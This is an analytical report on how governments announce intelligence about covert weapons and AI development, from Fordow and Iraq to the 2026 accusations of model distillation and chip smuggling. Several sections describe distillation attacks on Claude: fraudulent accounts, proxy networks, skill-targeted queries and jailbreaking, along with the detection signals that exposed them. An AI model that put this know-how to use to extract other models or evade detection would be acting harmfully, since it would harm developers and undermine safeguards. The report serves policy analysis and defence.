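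At the briefing, officials refused to say which of the three countries had found the plant, in what year, or when Iran had learned of the discovery. They would not say whether the centrifuges were already in place, and told reporters to wait for the inspectors. ISIS's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, another prepared document, gave officials a standard reply that the United States had watched the site for several years and that they would not go into more detail.

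Saying so little weakened the legal case. The IAEA's rules required a state to declare a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but Iran had announced in March 2007 that it no longer accepted that duty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility* reported that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran need not have declared the plant for another year. The officials argued that work on the plant began before March 2007, so Iran had broken the rule even if its withdrawal was valid. Iran dated the construction to 2008, and Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reported that the officials had offered no specific evidence to contradict this.

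Inter Press Service's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) also questioned an official's claim to reporters that the United States had information about the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". An intelligence source told the news agency that the US government's formal 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear work mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site. This criticism relies on one anonymous source, and the estimate may have left out closely held information. Still, the government could not easily answer it without publishing more.

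Inspectors visited the plant a month later and found it at an advanced stage of construction. Work at the site had begun between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). This supported the officials' account that the digging was old, though it did not establish when Iran decided to put centrifuges there. The inspectors confirmed that the plant existed and what it was for without anyone having to publish an intercept.

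Fordow then stayed under inspection and could no longer serve as a secret route to a bomb. In June 2010 the UN Security Council imposed further sanctions with Russian and Chinese support. Other disputes with Iran contributed to that vote, so it is hard to say how much the disclosure achieved. Iran kept the plant and later enriched uranium there.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, 2007–2008

Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, on the night of 5–6 September 2007. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018. Syria complained that the aircraft had entered its airspace but did not say what they had hit. The United States knew what they had hit, because Israel had shared photographs of the building that spring, but it said nothing publicly for more than seven months.

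On 24 April 2008 US intelligence officials briefed Congress and then reporters, and released a video. It combined satellite images with photographs someone took at the site. Some showed the building before Syria disguised its outline with extra walls and a false roof, and others showed parts of a reactor under construction inside. The officials pointed out similarities to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and one picture showed a manager from Yongbyon beside the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

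The officials did not explain how they had obtained the photographs. Syria could tell at once that they came from someone who had been inside or had copied that person's pictures. Later press reports claimed that Israeli agents had copied them from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. The source was probably less useful by April 2008, since the reactor was gone and Syria had had months to look for the leak.

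The officials had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They could think of no other convincing purpose for it, but they had not found a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, or any work on a bomb. After the errors over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003, the distinction showed which part of the case rested on physical evidence.

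That distinction had already affected policy. President George W. Bush later wrote that he had refused an Israeli request to bomb the site because his intelligence agencies could not confirm a weapons programme. Israel considered the reactor reason enough and attacked on its own. Governments that agree on what a building is can still disagree about whether they know enough to act.

The US officials said they had kept quiet because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate, which could have started a wider war. By April 2008 they thought that risk had fallen, and they wanted North Korea to account for its nuclear exports in talks then under way. But the delay gave Syria time to remove evidence. It demolished what remained of the building in October 2007 and later put up a new one on the same spot.

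The day after the briefing, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, complained that the agency had not received the information in time to check it. He also criticised Israel for using force before inspectors could establish the facts. Unlike at Fordow, inspectors had no intact site to visit.

Syria denied that it had built a reactor. It let IAEA inspectors in once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely, and refused to let the inspectors return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. An independent body had now supported the original finding, though less firmly and three years later. The agency's board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security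 Council, but the Council took no action.

### Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014–2018

The United States made its case against Russia's 9M729 cruise missile much more gradually. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. By 2013 US officials had concluded that Russia was testing a banned cruise missile and had raised the matter privately with Moscow.

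In July 2014 the US State Department, in its yearly report on arms control compliance, accused Russia of violating the treaty ban on possessing, producing or testing intermediate-range ground-launched cruise missiles. It did not name the missile or describe the tests. The accusation put the dispute on record, but outside experts could not tell which missile it concerned. Russia denied the charge, complained that it was vague and accused the United States of violations of its own, including launchers in Europe that Russia said could fire banned missiles.

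US officials gave Russia far more detail than they gave the public. The State Department's April 2017 report listed what they had passed on, including the names of the companies that made the missile and its launcher, and the coordinates of tests. This made it harder for Russia to claim in private that it did not understand the accusation. Because Russia's security services had already had a chance to study these details, publishing them later would do less harm.

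Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted that it complied with the treaty. Naming the missile narrowed the dispute from whether it existed to how far it could fly.

On 30 November 2018, the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed a state to test some missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range, if it intended to use them at sea or from aircraft. Russia had first flown the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

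This explained how Russia could have broken the treaty even though no single test would have looked like a violation to outsiders. Coats still did not say how the United States had measured the distances or established that both series of tests used the same missile. Four days later NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia was in violation. The Dutch government had said in November that its own intelligence confirmed the finding, so the allies were not relying only on the United States.

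In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. US officials stayed away, because seeing the canister could not show how far the missile had flown. The United States left the treaty that August, and Russia kept the missile. President Trump had already said he intended to withdraw before Coats spoke, so the final disclosure did more to win support for that decision than to save the treaty.

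### What the stages gained

In the Fordow and 9M729 cases, the accused received or expected private information before the public heard the full story. At Fordow, the order in which governments told others mattered, because Russia had a few days to consider its position before the talks and the IAEA received enough detail to ask immediately for access. With the 9M729, each public stage removed one Russian defence against the accusation, but the process took more than four years, and Russia kept deploying the missile.

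A second stage can also come from someone other than the government making the announcement. The inspectors at Fordow produced evidence that the three governments could cite without exposing their own sources. The same approach failed at Al Kibar because the evidence was gone. In 1949 there was no international inspectorate, but the British also sampled the radioactive air, and within two days of Truman's announcement TASS claimed that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

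Some of this applies to AI, but a government would have less time to gather evidence. Iran took years to build Fordow and could not move it. A government that waited for equally strong evidence of a covert training run might find nothing left to inspect, because the developer could already have finished the model and moved it. The government would also be unlikely to find anything like radioactive debris, which several countries can collect and test for themselves without exposing one another's spies.

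| Case | Detail published | Delay | Corroboration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, 1949 | An explosion "within recent weeks"; no date, site or method | 20 days after the first air sample | British sampling; simultaneous British and Canadian announcements | The Soviet Union claimed to have the bomb; US weapons spending rose |
| Fordow, 2009 | Site, size, likely purpose and earliest start; sources withheld | Several years of watching; four days after Iran's letter | Joint finding by three governments; IAEA inspection a month later | Iran admitted inspectors but kept the plant |
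| Al Kibar, 2008 | Photographs, a video and separate confidence levels; origin of the photographs withheld | About a year after Israel shared its photographs; seven months after the strike | IAEA finding of "very likely" in 2011 | The reactor was already gone; the Security Council did not act |
| 9M729, 2014–2018 | A charge, then a name, then the test pattern; measurements withheld | One year from private complaint to public charge; four more to the full account | Dutch intelligence; NATO's declaration in December 2018 | Russia admitted the missile existed but denied its range; the treaty ended |

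## How have governments and companies announced covert AI development so far?

No government appears to have announced a hidden AI programme with the kind of preparation that went into the Fordow disclosure. The public accusations of 2026 came mostly from the United States and were about Chinese companies. Some concerned chips that US export controls bar from China, and others distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. US officials made these claims anonymously, on social media and in a memo to their own departments. An AI company published its own findings, classified findings leaked to a newspaper, and journalists found banned hardware by reading loan documents.

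### The claim about DeepSeek's chips

On 23 February 2026 an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced, which US rules barred from shipment to China. The official did not qualify the claim that DeepSeek had used these chips. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought that the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the model had probably also learned from US models through distillation.

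The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and said only that the policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy complained about the "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the chips.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. This makes the claim harder to test, because a model with no such signs would fit both the official's account and training on other hardware. The prediction may have led DeepSeek to suspect an insider or an intercepted message, although the official may only have been guessing.

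Two former Biden officials immediately used the DeepSeek claim to argue against selling China chips such as the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, which Trump had decided in December to let Chinese firms buy. One said the claim showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China, and the other said H200s would be "a lifeline" for Chinese companies short of chips. The unnamed official never had to defend the evidence in public.

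The model was expected within about a week, but DeepSeek did not release a preview of V4, probably the same model, until 24 April. A week later, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, wrote that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, then gone back to Nvidia's. That supports the claim that DeepSeek used American chips. But Uren did not mention Blackwells, and he pointed out that Chinese companies have access to older Nvidia chips as well as any that get past the export controls. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim about Blackwells in Inner Mongolia.

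The US government has not had to prove the claim about DeepSeek either. The obvious penalty was to add DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive US exports. HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* recounts a June report by the news agency that had carried the original claim. The agency reported that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

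### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published a much more detailed accusation on the same day. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had got around this by using proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts.

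The company gave a separate count for each developer:

- MiniMax: more than 13 million exchanges, mostly aimed at coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot: more than 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis, reasoning and computer use.
- DeepSeek: more than 150,000, including requests for Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and to grade answers.

DeepSeek was the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so the breakdown gave readers a very different impression than the total alone would have.

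The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could produce. Anthropic said it had detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. To work out who was responsible, it compared IP addresses and request metadata. It said the metadata led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

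Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also matched the timing of the queries to MiniMax's public product plans. This evidence connects the queries to a model under development more closely than account records alone could, but it does not prove that MiniMax used the responses for training.

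Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but withheld much of what an outsider would need to check them. It did not publish the addresses, the account names, the researchers' names or which companies had supported its findings. It also did not explain how it separated the developers' requests from those of other customers, although it said that one proxy network had deliberately mixed the two. It shared technical indicators privately with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

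Anthropic had in effect produced a tearline, but it could reveal more than an intelligence agency could because it was risking less. The three developers could now vary their payment methods and timing, but they would still have to send queries to Claude, so Anthropic could keep looking for new patterns. An agency that loses a human source may have no comparable way to keep collecting information.

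Other US companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). Uren noted that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. These complaints make it more likely that the activity was real, but they all came from competitors of the accused companies. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls, saying that distillation at this scale needs advanced chips.

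### Theft or ordinary use?

The three developers do not appear to have publicly responded to Anthropic's figures. The fullest rebuttal came from academics in China. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a standard technique that researchers formally introduced in 2015. Anthropic had also called it "widely used and legitimate". Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the Fudan article questions why the same practice is theft when Chinese companies do it.

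It also accuses US companies of a double standard. Cursor, a US coding company, launched a model in March 2026 that turned out to use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its base. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, mocked Anthropic for complaining about stolen material.

These comparisons have little bearing on the conduct that Anthropic alleged. Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbade access from China and said that the developers had used false accounts to get around the ban. If that is right, they broke Anthropic's terms of service. Whether they also stole intellectual property is less certain because, as the Fudan article points out, no clear legal precedent covers distilling a competitor's model.

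Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. The Fudan article argues that copying outputs cannot transfer a model's architecture or efficiency, and that DeepSeek and others developed important improvements of their own. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the developers, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company. The number of exchanges can't show how much a model gained, because a few well-chosen answers may be more useful than millions of routine ones.

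### The White House memorandum, NSTM-4

On 23 April the US government made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent department heads a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, along with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

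Defense One reported that Kratsios's memo cited no specific company. Two months earlier, Anthropic had named three developers and given separate counts, targets and methods of attribution for each. The memo's figure of "tens of thousands" of accounts was compatible with Anthropic's 24,000, but readers could not treat it as independent confirmation because they could not tell whether the government had found the same accounts, had counted others or was repeating what companies had told it.

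The need to protect sources does not fully explain why the memo left out the companies' names, since Anthropic had already published them and repeating them would not have revealed any new detection method. But naming the companies would have committed the US government to the accusation the month before Trump's trip to Beijing. Axios wrote in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* that the accusation could complicate the trip even without names. Uren suggested that the trip might also explain why the memo did not mention chip controls, which he considered the government's most effective tool.

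The public memo named no company, but the next day the State Department reportedly sent a cable telling US diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also reportedly sent a formal message to Beijing. Washington thus combined a public statement with private warnings to other governments and a private notice to China, though journalists saw the cable within days. China's embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

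Kratsios also wrote that the distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times, but that they let foreign developers release products that seem comparable on selected tests. He promised to share information with US AI companies about the tactics and the "actors involved", and to help the companies coordinate their defences. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The companies might therefore learn names that had not been made public. Uren doubted that any of this would deter Chinese developers, because similar measures had done little to stop earlier thefts of intellectual property.

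### Naming Moonshot

Three months later, on 22 July, Kratsios did name a company, writing on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Moonshot had unveiled the model, Kimi K3, five days earlier. According to AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he added that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distillation that let it switch quickly between methods of access. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell family, and used such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

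This accusation named Moonshot without published evidence, and its details gave the company clues about where the information came from. Anthropic's logs could show accounts being replaced or requests switching routes, but would be less likely to show that Moonshot ran the switching from an internal platform. Moonshot might therefore suspect an insider or intercepted messages, although analysts could have inferred the platform from the traffic. The reference to Thailand might also lead it to suspect suppliers or data centre staff there.

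Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited another kind of evidence, saying that US authorities were "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's output, and a second model trained on that output may reproduce it. In the remarks that AFP quoted, Bessent did not explain how authorities detected the watermarks. Text from American models is common on the internet, so Chinese developers could have trained on it by accident. The watermarks would be stronger evidence if investigators could rule that out. Bessent's statement may also have encouraged Chinese developers to look for the watermarks and remove them.

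China's embassy called Kratsios's claims "entirely unfounded", and its foreign ministry objected to the politicisation of technology, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot did not immediately respond.

*White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that some industry experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together. The Commerce Department had also restricted Fable on 12 June, only five weeks before K3 appeared. But Kratsios had not claimed that Fable was the main source. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, and if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right, a developer can redirect its queries to a new model within a day.

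Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to the Entity List, but four months after the accusation, Moonshot was still not on the list. The Commerce Department added no organisations to the list between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, when it added seven, all linked to a different company, Megaspeed.

### A bill that would require a public list

Congress has considered making such announcements routine. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on 15 April. The bill calls unauthorised distillation of a closed American model a "model extraction attack". As introduced, it would have agencies work through several steps:

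- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State would complete an assessment of which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and which had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
- The assessment would also identify government agencies in China, Russia or other designated countries that had helped, and estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years.
- Within 210 days, the Secretary of Commerce would report the findings to two congressional committees, with yearly updates for three years. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

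According to Just Security's analysis, the bill's later sections would have the government publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would vote on whether to add the identified entities to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their property under emergency economic powers. The freeze is optional (the bill uses the word "may"), which leaves room to bargain with a company that promises to stop.

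Officials could infer an attacker's purpose from the volume and timing of queries, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic described very similar signs in February. The assessment would also have to cover the strengths and weaknesses of different detection methods. Officials would have good reason to put the weaknesses in the classified annex, because they would be useful to an attacker.

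Supporters and critics disagree about how much evidence the public would see. Just Security argues that existing blacklist decisions often rest on undisclosed evidence, and that a list with regular reports would create a record that Congress and the public could examine. The list would also give the government its own findings, whereas the debate has so far relied on the companies that were targeted. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics say the list could instead repeat those companies' claims without independent checks, and they want a public summary of the evidence behind every accusation.

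The same critics object to the definition of an attack because a breach of a company's terms of service could count as one, and companies write those terms and can change them at any time. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would still cover the conduct Anthropic described but protect a researcher who only broke a contract term.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It then needed a vote of the full House, though supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. It does not appear to have become law by early December. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). In October, members of both parties proposed a narrower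 bill under which the federal standards agency, NIST, would help develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

### The Megaspeed leak

The US government's most sensitive known finding of the year became public through a news report rather than an official announcement. In October 2026, Swan, Haberman and colleagues, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, described classified intelligence about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese firms. According to people briefed on the surveillance, US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Chinese intelligence. The officials were reportedly alarmed because she had direct access to Nvidia's chief executive,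 Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

The sources spoke anonymously because the findings were classified, and they said the surveillance was continuing. An authorised statement could have described the suspected diversion of chips without mentioning surveillance, but the leak made the surveillance the main news. If the account is correct, Alice Huang and anyone working with her learned that US agencies were watching and could change how they communicated. No public evidence shows whether they did so or what the agencies lost.

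The leak also gave the public information that officials might never have released. Trump had reportedly heard the findings about a year earlier and decided not to act. US agencies sometimes warn people whom foreign spies are targeting, but they had not warned Jensen Huang. Protecting surveillance is a common reason for withholding such warnings, but Swan and colleagues could not establish whether it was the reason in this case. They also reported that, when Trump first heard the findings, US officials did not believe Huang knew of any intelligence gathering.

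The White House, the CIA and the National Security Agency declined to comment, and Alice Huang did not respond to the reporters. China's embassy called the allegation "groundless smears and slanders". Megaspeed said that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate, and later said that its business was lawful and that Alice Huang had left the company in August 2025. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

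No official has publicly confirmed the central allegation. In November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a Chinese spy and that the FBI was investigating, according to the Chinese state media report *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (Global Times, 2026). His statement does not refute the leak, because an intelligence agency may reach a judgement on evidence that prosecutors find insufficient. The broadcaster NPR said it could not independently verify the claims.

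The official account of Megaspeed was much narrower. In a joint statement on 17 November, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation. Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity" while monitoring for chip diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Swan and colleagues had already described what seems to be part of that activity. A Commerce official who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which suggested that someone was moving it through the site instead of installing it.

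On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the department would now refuse them licences by default. The listing came two years after the inquiry began but only weeks after the leak. Publicity probably hastened the decision, since members of Congress and Bessent had publicly criticised the delay. The effect on supply is less certain. A former official argued that the department had left out a designation needed to cover chips made abroad, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concluded that other rules already covered advanced chips.

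Nvidia's account also changed. In November 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that June, after some Megaspeed employees resisted an inspection of their systems. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that "computers are being smuggled" into China with Nvidia chips inside, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. He still said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, but allowed that it might have been smuggling in 2025.

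KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that lawmakers who had questioned Nvidia's general counsel in private that week said he had contradicted his chief executive. The general claim that Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally now has support from Nvidia itself, but investigators have not yet publicly proved that Megaspeed sent them there.

### Blackwell servers in public filings

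Bloomberg journalists then found banned hardware in China without using any secret source. On 27 November they reported that two companies had installed Nvidia Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data centre (*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, The Straits Times). One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan. The bank's filings with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number.

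The journalists entered the serial number into a public warranty database and found that the equipment was made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and that its model name matched a GB300 NVL72 rack. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a server with Blackwell chips in the papers for another loan. Customs records also showed a shipment from Malaysia to Kezhan labelled as a "storage chassis", but its product code was for computing servers, and its price of $264,108 a unit was far too high for a storage chassis.

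This evidence is narrower than the February claim about DeepSeek but much easier to check, because anyone with the serial number could repeat the search. The documents do not show how the rack reached Shanghai or whether anyone had trained a model on it. They cover only equipment that companies had offered as collateral, which was a tiny part of a site with a reported goal of 800,000 servers.

The link to Megaspeed is also incomplete. Shuoyao has confirmed that it is a Megaspeed service provider but says they have only an ordinary commercial relationship. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the hardware, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Gigabyte said it follows the law but would not say who bought the rack, and Nvidia did not respond.

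In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese firms planned to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in the western region of Xinjiang. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) notes that people familiar with US investigations had not known of plans on that scale and doubted that smugglers could supply so many chips. US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. The tenders were weaker evidence than the Shanghai loan papers because they showed what companies wanted to buy, while the loan papers described particular machines that borrowers said they already owned.

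A government that had learned of the Shanghai site from a spy could cite such filings in its announcement without mentioning the spy. But publishing the method may make it less useful in the future. Kezhan disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site but left out their serial numbers, which made the servers harder to trace. Other borrowers can leave out serial numbers too.

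## Will an announcement be believed if the evidence stays secret?

Anyone with the serial number of the Shanghai rack could repeat the journalists' search. Governments can rarely offer the public a check like that, because their best evidence often comes from a source they want to protect. Outsiders then have to judge a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

People who can't see the evidence can still consider the speaker's record on similar claims and what the speaker would lose by being wrong, which is usually more for a named minister than for an unnamed official. They can also consider whether the claim is specific enough to check and whether people with separate evidence agree. The United States' 2003 case against Iraq looked strong on all four counts, but most of it was wrong.

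### Iraq, 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, spent about 90 minutes telling the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build a nuclear one. "These are not assertions," he said in his *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (Powell, 2003). He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs of named sites and, according to PBS (2003), held up a mock vial of anthrax.

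His most vivid claim was that Iraq made biological weapons in factories on trucks and railway wagons. He showed detailed drawings of the equipment and said there were at least seven such factories, which used perhaps 18 trucks in all. He cited four sources: a chemical engineer who had supervised one of the factories and seen an accident that killed 12 technicians in 1998, a civil engineer, a third person "in a position to know", and an Iraqi major who had defected.

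The chemical engineer, an asylum seeker in Germany whom the intelligence agencies called Curveball, had invented his story. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, found in its *Case Study* of Iraq that he had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile factories, while two of the other sources had supplied one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared the major a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report. One of the agency's officials knew about the warning and attended the meetings to check Powell's speech, but did not realise that the information under discussion came from the major.

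The German service that handled Curveball refused to let the CIA question him. A CIA division chief told the commission that in autumn 2002 a German representative had privately called Curveball a possible fabricator and said his service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. Satellite images showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took, but analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. Some CIA officers argued against using Curveball's claims. Powell spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but the commission found no evidence that anyone told him about the officers' concerns.

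In December 2002 the German intelligence service agreed that the United States could use Curveball's claims publicly if it protected him as a source. His family was still in Iraq, which was a good reason to hide his identity. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from learning how much of the case depended on one man whom the CIA had not questioned.

Other parts of the speech were less certain than they sounded. Powell gave a "conservative estimate" that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. The figure matched the agencies' formal estimate of October 2002, in which they cautioned that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile. Dudding writes in the *Yale Law Journal* that the unclassified summary released to the public left out every dissent and exaggerated the conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also found that officials routinely dropped caveats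 and probabilities when they spoke in public.

Powell admitted that experts disagreed about some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy. He said most US experts thought they were for centrifuges, while others thought they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

The inspectors soon questioned the claims they could check. On 14 February their head, Hans Blix, addressed Powell's claim that satellite images showed decontamination trucks at a munitions depot. Blix said the two images were taken weeks apart and the activity could have been routine. On 7 March he reported that inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories but no evidence of banned mobile factories. The same day, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA said his inspectors had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets, and that documents describing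 an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were not authentic.

Iraq's own denials had little credibility because it had lied to inspectors for years. Its ambassador, Aldouri (2003), complained that he had been given seven minutes to answer Powell. In March, Powell, who wanted Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, told the Council that inspectors should not have to "look under every rock" (White House, 2003). The WMD Commission later found that intelligence analysts had also wanted such proof, and that some of them treated the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

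The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no mobile weapons factories and no substantial chemical stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after that year. The agencies had been right that Iraq had missiles exceeding the UN's range limits. Travel records showed that Curveball was abroad during the accident he claimed to have seen.

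Powell had given the Council an unusual amount of detail, but much of it did not help anyone test his claims. The drawings showed how a mobile factory might work but were not evidence that Iraq had built one. US officials had also treated a contractor's supposed replica of the design as support for Curveball's account. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built a replica and that only the drawings existed.

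### What the inquiries said about uncertainty

According to the Arms Control Association, the commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the same report, some 200 pages in, described two CIA analysts who had lost their posts for "causing waves" about Curveball. Whether or not this counts as political pressure, analysts who doubted him had reason to keep quiet.

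The agencies stated high confidence in their judgements on biological and chemical weapons and moderate confidence in the one on nuclear weapons, but all three were wrong. The judgements were also not independent. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons had come from the confidence about biological weapons, so Curveball had influenced both. The word "credible" also misled readers. Analysts meant that Curveball's account was technically plausible, but a policymaker could easily take it to mean that he was reliable.

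The commission wanted analysts to admit how little evidence they had and how uncertain it was. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review recommended that governments using intelligence in public debate explain its limits and keep assessment separate from advocacy. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the British government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

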